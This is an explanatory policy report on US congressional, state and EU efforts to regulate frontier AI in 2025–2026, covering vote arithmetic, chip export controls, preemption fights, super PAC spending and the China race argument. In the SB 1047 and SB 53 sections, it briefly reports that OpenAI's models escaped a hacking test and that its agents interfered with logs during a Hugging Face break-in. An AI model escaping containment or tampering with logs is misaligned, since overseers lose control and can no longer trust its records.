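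Stricter bills need more Republican votes, because a Republican has to replace each Democrat who votes no. If Sanders's ban lost 15 of 56 Democrats, it would need 19 Republicans to reach 60, and so far it has none. Popli quotes Slotkin: "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." That is a fair description of floor votes on frontier AI, but Slotkin's pause can't become law without several Republican votes.

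If Trump vetoed an AI safety bill, the Senate's 60-vote rule would be almost irrelevant, because overriding him would take 67 votes there. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes and then pass a licensing law on their own, but to override a veto they would need about one in five House Republicans and at least a quarter of Senate Republicans. Only eight House Republicans helped to launch the AI safety caucus, and joining it didn't commit them to any bill.

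In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, so public opinion is not the main obstacle. But "guardrails" is vague enough that a senator can vote against licensing and still claim to agree with that majority.

### The annual defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, avoids many of these problems. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so leaders always find time for it. Most members are unwilling to vote against the military over one provision they dislike. A veto is also less of a threat. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, and it was of a defence bill, in January 2021, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

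The latest attempt to use this route concerns computer chips. In July 2026, supporters moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China their most powerful AI chips for at least 18 months. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Leaders then had to agree on a single text.

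Opponents wanted a defence bill without the chip rules. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the rules would harm the American AI chip industry. Such objections worked in 2025, when negotiators dropped a chip provision from the final defence bill. The Senate's version would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China.

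The supporters got further this time. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and were expected to release the full package within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it.

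Adding a measure to the defence bill avoids the wait for a separate floor vote, but by custom, congressional leaders still consult the senior members of the relevant committees before adding anything outside military policy. A limit on frontier models would probably need agreement from both parties' leaders on the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any of the four could block it privately, without a vote.

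The chip measures also hold back China, which gave them a political advantage that a limit on American models would lack. By then, Nvidia was an unusually weak opponent because Democrats were promising to investigate it. Hendrix and Jackson report that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, addressed the defence bill's export controls, among other subjects, in a statement on Nvidia on 23 November.

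A narrower AI measure could take the same route. A committee has already approved Obernolte's CAISI bill, and a duty to report serious incidents would be easy to present as a security measure. Timing is a serious problem for stricter rules. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the first one the new majority writes will probably become law at the end of 2027. If it contained the SAFE AI Act with its present 18-month delay, most of the Act's rules would take effect in mid-2029.

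## How do the White House, industry money and the race with China affect the outcome?

President Donald Trump could veto any AI bill that Congress passes, and in September he saw no need for new rules. He intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). He named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, but the department enforces existing laws, and no federal law forbids training or releasing a dangerous model.

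That week Trump also told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. He has started calling all AI "superintelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. This could hurt Sanders's bill, since anyone who uses the word this way will think a ban on superintelligence covers every chatbot.

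### Trump's orders

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. New York's governor still signed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, less than two weeks later.

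By the middle of 2026 the administration had become more worried about AI itself. An order in early June set up voluntary tests, led by the National Security Agency, of how well companies' frontier models can hack. Bullock writes that officials were even considering compulsory approval of models before release, as with new drugs.

Trump's opposition seems weaker than his speeches suggest. His administration has already forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and, as Hashim and colleagues reported, told developers to hire outside auditors. A testing bill would mostly write these practices into law, and Trump could take credit for it. Congress has never sent him a frontier AI bill, so he has not had to sign or veto one. He would be much less likely to sign a bill pausing development, because it would contradict what he says about winning the race with China.

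A president can stop a bill without vetoing it, because his party has little reason to fight for a bill it expects him to reject. Senate Democrats will need some Republican votes even after January. Trump may also prefer arrangements he can change alone. An order or a voluntary pledge leaves him free to treat each company as he likes, while the FRONTIER Act would make officials give written reasons and offer hearings.

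### The fight over state laws

Preemption divides people who agree that AI is dangerous. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as a small part of Trump's tax and spending bill. A budget bill like this needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but each provision must concern the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the moratorium a condition for federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

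Members of both parties objected to the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey, and 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

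The 99–1 result exaggerates how many senators oppose preemption. Ted Cruz had led the effort to keep the moratorium and voted to remove it only when that effort was clearly going to fail. The moratorium also included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so a senator could reject it and still accept preemption that came with federal rules. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December, days before Trump signed the order against state laws.

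Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill before Lori Trahan agreed, according to Bullock. In the resulting draft, the Great American AI Act, Obernolte accepted real duties for AI companies and Trahan accepted a three-year limit on state power. Bullock called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

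Some of the harshest criticism came from groups that want strict AI rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state rules into a ceiling. Roll Call reported that his group was already running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, when the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because of preemption.

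Trahan, Carson and Steinhauser disagree mainly about what Congress and the states will do next. A modest federal law may be worth three years of preemption if Congress is unlikely to pass anything stronger soon, but probably not if states are about to pass much stronger laws. Bullock took the second view, because states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws and will want stricter ones as models improve.

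Bullock thinks most safety advocates would accept or at least tolerate federal rules that replace only the state laws on the same subject. But courts would probably read the draft more broadly. It might also override a state law to protect children from chatbots, if companies could obey that law only by changing how they train their models. This gave child safety campaigners, who are influential in both parties, a reason to oppose a bill about catastrophic risk.

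Preemption can't fully explain why these bills stall. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill does not preempt state laws, and it has not left committee either. The split over preemption also doesn't always follow party lines. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, sponsors the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for her state's laws. But Cruz and most of the industry want one national standard, so a Senate bill without preemption will have fewer potential Republican supporters.

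### Who spent money on the 2026 elections

Thomas Massie thinks Congress doesn't act because the industry pays for its campaigns. Newsweek reported that after Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to campaign for strong guardrails, Massie replied with a remark about biting "the hand that feeds it". Massie wanted a president and cabinet who would break out of what he called a "doom loop".

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, dominate AI campaign spending. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Industry committees also want to punish lawmakers who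 push state AI rules, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Estimates of total spending differ because they count different things. Stan cites $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gets a much larger total by including the cryptocurrency industry. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counts only direct spending by pro-AI groups up to late October, which came to just over $29 million, with about $18.5 million going to Republicans and $11 million to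 Democrats.

Companies also lobby members directly, which costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Lobbying reports list bills and subjects but not which side the lobbyist took, so these figures don't show what the companies wanted. Anthropic lobbied against the 2025 moratorium on state laws, which reportedly annoyed the White House.

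### What the money bought

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

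Bores lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much. The industry defeated one of its best-known opponents, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the race is poor evidence that voters punish candidates for supporting AI rules. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After June the networks were more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Nearly three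 quarters of the money in those twelve races went to the losing side.

These defeats don't prove that voters were rejecting AI money. Democrats had a very good year, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the safety side supported. Crypto companies also supplied much of the money in White's count. The results do show that industry money can't guarantee a win in a competitive seat. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

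Massie's charge is about votes in Congress, where there is much less evidence. Researchers usually look for influence by comparing members' votes with their funding, but no frontier AI bill has had a floor vote. The one big Senate vote on AI rules was 99–1, too lopsided for a useful comparison between senators who took industry money and those who didn't. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because political committees tend to fund politicians who already agree with them.

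Money could also keep a bill from reaching a vote or scare members into silence, and spending reports wouldn't show either effect. However, dozens of members called for urgent AI action in September, three months after Bores lost, so the threat can't have been very effective. Some of the money is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

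Congress has also acted against the wishes of rich technology companies. The 99–1 vote blocked something that much of the industry wanted, and party leaders agreed to put chip export limits in the defence bill despite Nvidia's opposition. Massie could better defend the narrower claim that money helps the industry shape the details of a law, such as how much state power it overrides.

Some leading labs say they want to be regulated, but that doesn't prove Massie wrong, since he complains partly that executives write their own rules. OpenAI says it wants a federal law that raises safety standards, while Brockman funds a network that wants light regulation. One bill could satisfy both by setting modest national rules and overriding stricter state ones. A company's support for a specific bill that could keep its own models off the market would be much better evidence that it wants to be regulated.

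### The argument about China

Opponents of a pause say it would give China the lead. Whether a particular law would have this effect depends on how long it delays American companies, how far ahead they are, and how fast Chinese companies can progress.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are nine months ahead. If they stop for a year and China continues at full speed, China ends up three months ahead. If export controls cut China's speed in half, it makes only six months of progress, and the United States is still three months ahead. In both cases, the United States would lose its lead if the pause lasted two and a half years, about how long the Sanders–Casar pause might last. A 45-day emergency order against one model could delay that company by a month and a half at most.

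The objection is therefore strong against a long pause but weak against most of the testing and blocking bills. It also depends on the American lead being small, yet the administration describes it as large. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China's own AI chip industry is "probably many years behind". If Bessent and Trump are right about the lead, the United States can accept some delay and still stay ahead. Bessent disagrees, arguing that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are already using.

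Supporters of limits answer the China argument differently. Casar would start the pause without waiting for an international ban. That makes sense if superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, but American companies would have to pause while diplomats were still negotiating. Khanna wants an agreement with China under which neither country would lose ground if both complied, but Congress can't force Xi to sign it.

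Slotkin would stop American development and chip sales to China at the same time, which follows the logic of the example above. Amodei's position is similar. He would accept a verifiable pause that included China, but considers one unlikely. Without one, he wants democracies to control the pace of AI through strong regulation, while slowing China with chip controls, better security at AI labs and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. These measures would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, so Amodei has a business reason to support them.

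Chip limits might slow China less than Slotkin and Amodei hope. Bessent said that the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, the company's second-tier product, and that Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. Ending these small sales would change little. Closing other routes might do more, such as Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, which the Commerce Department restricted in November.

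Slotkin also compares AI with nuclear power and argues that the country has experience "putting left and right limits" around a dangerous technology. Nuclear power is a better precedent for licensing than for a pause. After 1946 the United States kept nuclear technology under strict government control but continued building bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

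Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September led to talks but no limits on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

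Bessent hoped the next meeting would also let the two countries compare how they test models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed | What remains unclear |
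|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on AI's risks and benefits | Whether they will share testing methods |
| Incident channel | A way to send warnings | Which incidents count, who staffs it and what follows a warning |
| Military AI | Humans take part in decisions about military action | Whether this covers all decisions or only major operations |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A general commitment to manage AI safety | What the guardrails are |

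The military agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major operations, which would leave armies much more freedom. None of the four items restricts what a company may train or release.

The talks weaken the claim that China refuses to discuss AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi's statement required no concession from China and is no evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

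Congress could also fill a gap on the American side of the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported Bessent's view that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. But no federal law requires American developers to report such incidents, so the White House might have nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule would help, and it wouldn't slow American companies down.

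## Where have legislators succeeded in passing limits, and what was lost on the way?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California, New York and the European Union have. None of their laws caps computing power, stops a company from training a model or requires a licence. Legislators in both states first voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but each governor got rid of that rule.

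### California's first attempt

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, cleared California's legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety plan and the ability to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would also have banned using or releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties.

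That ban was a binding limit that covered a company's internal use as well as releases. However, it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so it probably wouldn't have prohibited the hacking test in which OpenAI's models escaped. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

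Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he argued that a bill aimed at the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that took account of where people use a system. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had resisted the bill.

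The objection about size can't fully explain Newsom's veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. That law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Why SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier AI. They published their report in June 2025, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers.

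Legislators weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped annual outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

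One surviving duty, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks, is stronger than it looks. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, California can fine the company for releasing it anyway. But the company chooses what to promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is also less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

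SB 53 had several advantages over SB 1047. It required much less of companies, and Newsom had commissioned the report behind it. Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, but the industry as a whole did not. Days before the final vote, two business groups still opposed it, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

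Even Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

### How New York's law changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required large developers to have safeguards and a safety plan, and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploying" included most of a company's own use of the model.

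Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with one nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The technology industry had been pressing for changes, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators and the governor appeared to reach a stalemate, but legislative leaders eventually won some stronger terms, according to City & State New York (2025). Hochul signed the original act in December on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

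| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Duties for cloud companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
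| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's final law is still somewhat stronger than California's. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so some duties could grow without another vote by the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current filing on their ownership and contact details.

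The filing requirement works more like a business registration than a licence, because the filing contains nothing about whether a model is safe. A company that refused to file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees it owed. That penalty would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

By early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which keeps the outside audits that California dropped. CSIS describes the audits as a hard obligation. The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with the other state laws.

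### How the state laws have worked so far

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record yet. California's has been in force since January 2026, but there is little public evidence of its effects. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027.

The most detailed study is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the government checks their claims. The study calls the law "a critical first step", but its recommendations suggest that the checking is still weak. It recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

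The study comes from people with close ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that inspired SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. A co-author now works for the state office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well but are not outside judges of whether the approach was right.

Americans for Responsible Innovation is more critical, arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. xAI's thin safety framework is an example of what the rules allow.

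The Hugging Face break-in shows another gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, so OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in because its agents interfered with logs. But that rule applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute. SB 1047 would have covered the break-in more clearly. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

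### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models than either state's law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that about 18 models were above that level and only three were above 10^26. Developers of models above 10^25 must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking. The EU's AI Office can also apply these duties to a smaller model if it poses similar risks, which partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

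The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this. A voluntary code of practice adds specifics, such as deadlines of two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts. Industry complained that this went beyond the Act, and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

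The Act is also the only one of these laws that lets officials take a model off the market. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers took effect in August 2026. They give companies a strong reason to cooperate, but they don't let the Commission stop a training run in California or keep a company from using its own model there.

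European negotiators had already ruled out stricter measures. National governments were reluctant to impose any duties on frontier developers, according to CSIS, and legislators never considered compulsory shutdown powers or duties for cloud companies like those in SB 1047. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but not its duties for frontier models.

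### Halts on building data centres

New York's legislature also passed a one-year halt on data centre permits on 4 June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill covered sites with a peak load above 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

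On 14 July Hochul imposed a narrower halt by executive order. For a year, the order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters.

The order limits where companies can house AI but not what they can build. King (2026) reported in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* that the order's stated purpose is to protect the environment and electricity customers. The order will probably have little effect on AI, because developers can go to another state and New York has almost no data centres, according to the title of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. It may matter more for future growth, since by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid.

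Even a site just below the limit could be useful for frontier AI. With 50 megawatts, a company could run roughly 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide halt on data centers before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. Voters approved many local restrictions in November, but these, like statewide halts, would slow frontier AI only if enough places adopted them that companies ran out of suitable sites.

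### How strong are the laws that passed?

| Measure | In force or passed | Passed by a legislature, then lost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | SB 53; final RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Both vetoed or replaced bills also had disclosure duties |
| Evaluation mandate | EU AI Act; Illinois's audits | SB 1047's annual audits |
| Power to block a release | EU AI Act, within the European market | SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, through the courts |
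| Licensing, compute cap, pause or ban on AI | None | None |

The EU's place in the table is approximate, since the Act lets developers do their own evaluations. New York's data centre order doesn't fit in the table because it pauses construction, not AI development. Outside these democracies, China in practice requires companies to get approval before offering chatbots to the public. That is a form of licensing, but government agencies wrote the rules, and much of the review concerns political content.

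### What the successes have in common

The clearest common factor in the American cases is whether the executive supported the bill. Governors blocked SB 1047 and Maine's data centre halt after the legislatures had passed them. The RAISE Act became law because legislators accepted most of Governor Hochul's rewrite. Britain also fits the pattern, as its government has the votes to regulate frontier AI but has not introduced a bill.

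Narrow bills have also done better, and CSIS reaches the same conclusion about the states. But a bill doesn't have to be as narrow as SB 53 to pass. Illinois kept its audits, and the EU passed broader duties as part of a much larger law that the Commission had proposed in 2021. ChatGPT's release in 2022 gave European legislators a reason to add rules for general-purpose models to the pending bill.

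Even partial industry acceptance helps a bill. Anthropic's support let Wiener show that a frontier developer could accept SB 53, though several business groups still objected.

Legislators don't seem to need a recent incident to pass limits. The EU Act, SB 53 and the first RAISE Act all passed before the alarms of 2026. Illinois passed its stricter bill within about two months of Anthropic's Mythos announcement. The announcement may have helped, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

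There are too few cases to separate the causes of success. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the bill became weaker, an expert group published its report, and Anthropic gave its support, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The cases also influenced one another. New York borrowed California's text, and CSIS notes that many of the same experts and companies were involved on both sides of the Atlantic. One researcher, Rishi Bommasani, worked on both California's expert report and the EU's code.

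New York offers the best evidence of how governors affect these limits because its legislature had already passed the stronger text when Hochul demanded changes. The case shows that she had the power to remove the release ban, but because the industry was lobbying at the same time, it is unclear how much the companies influenced her decision.
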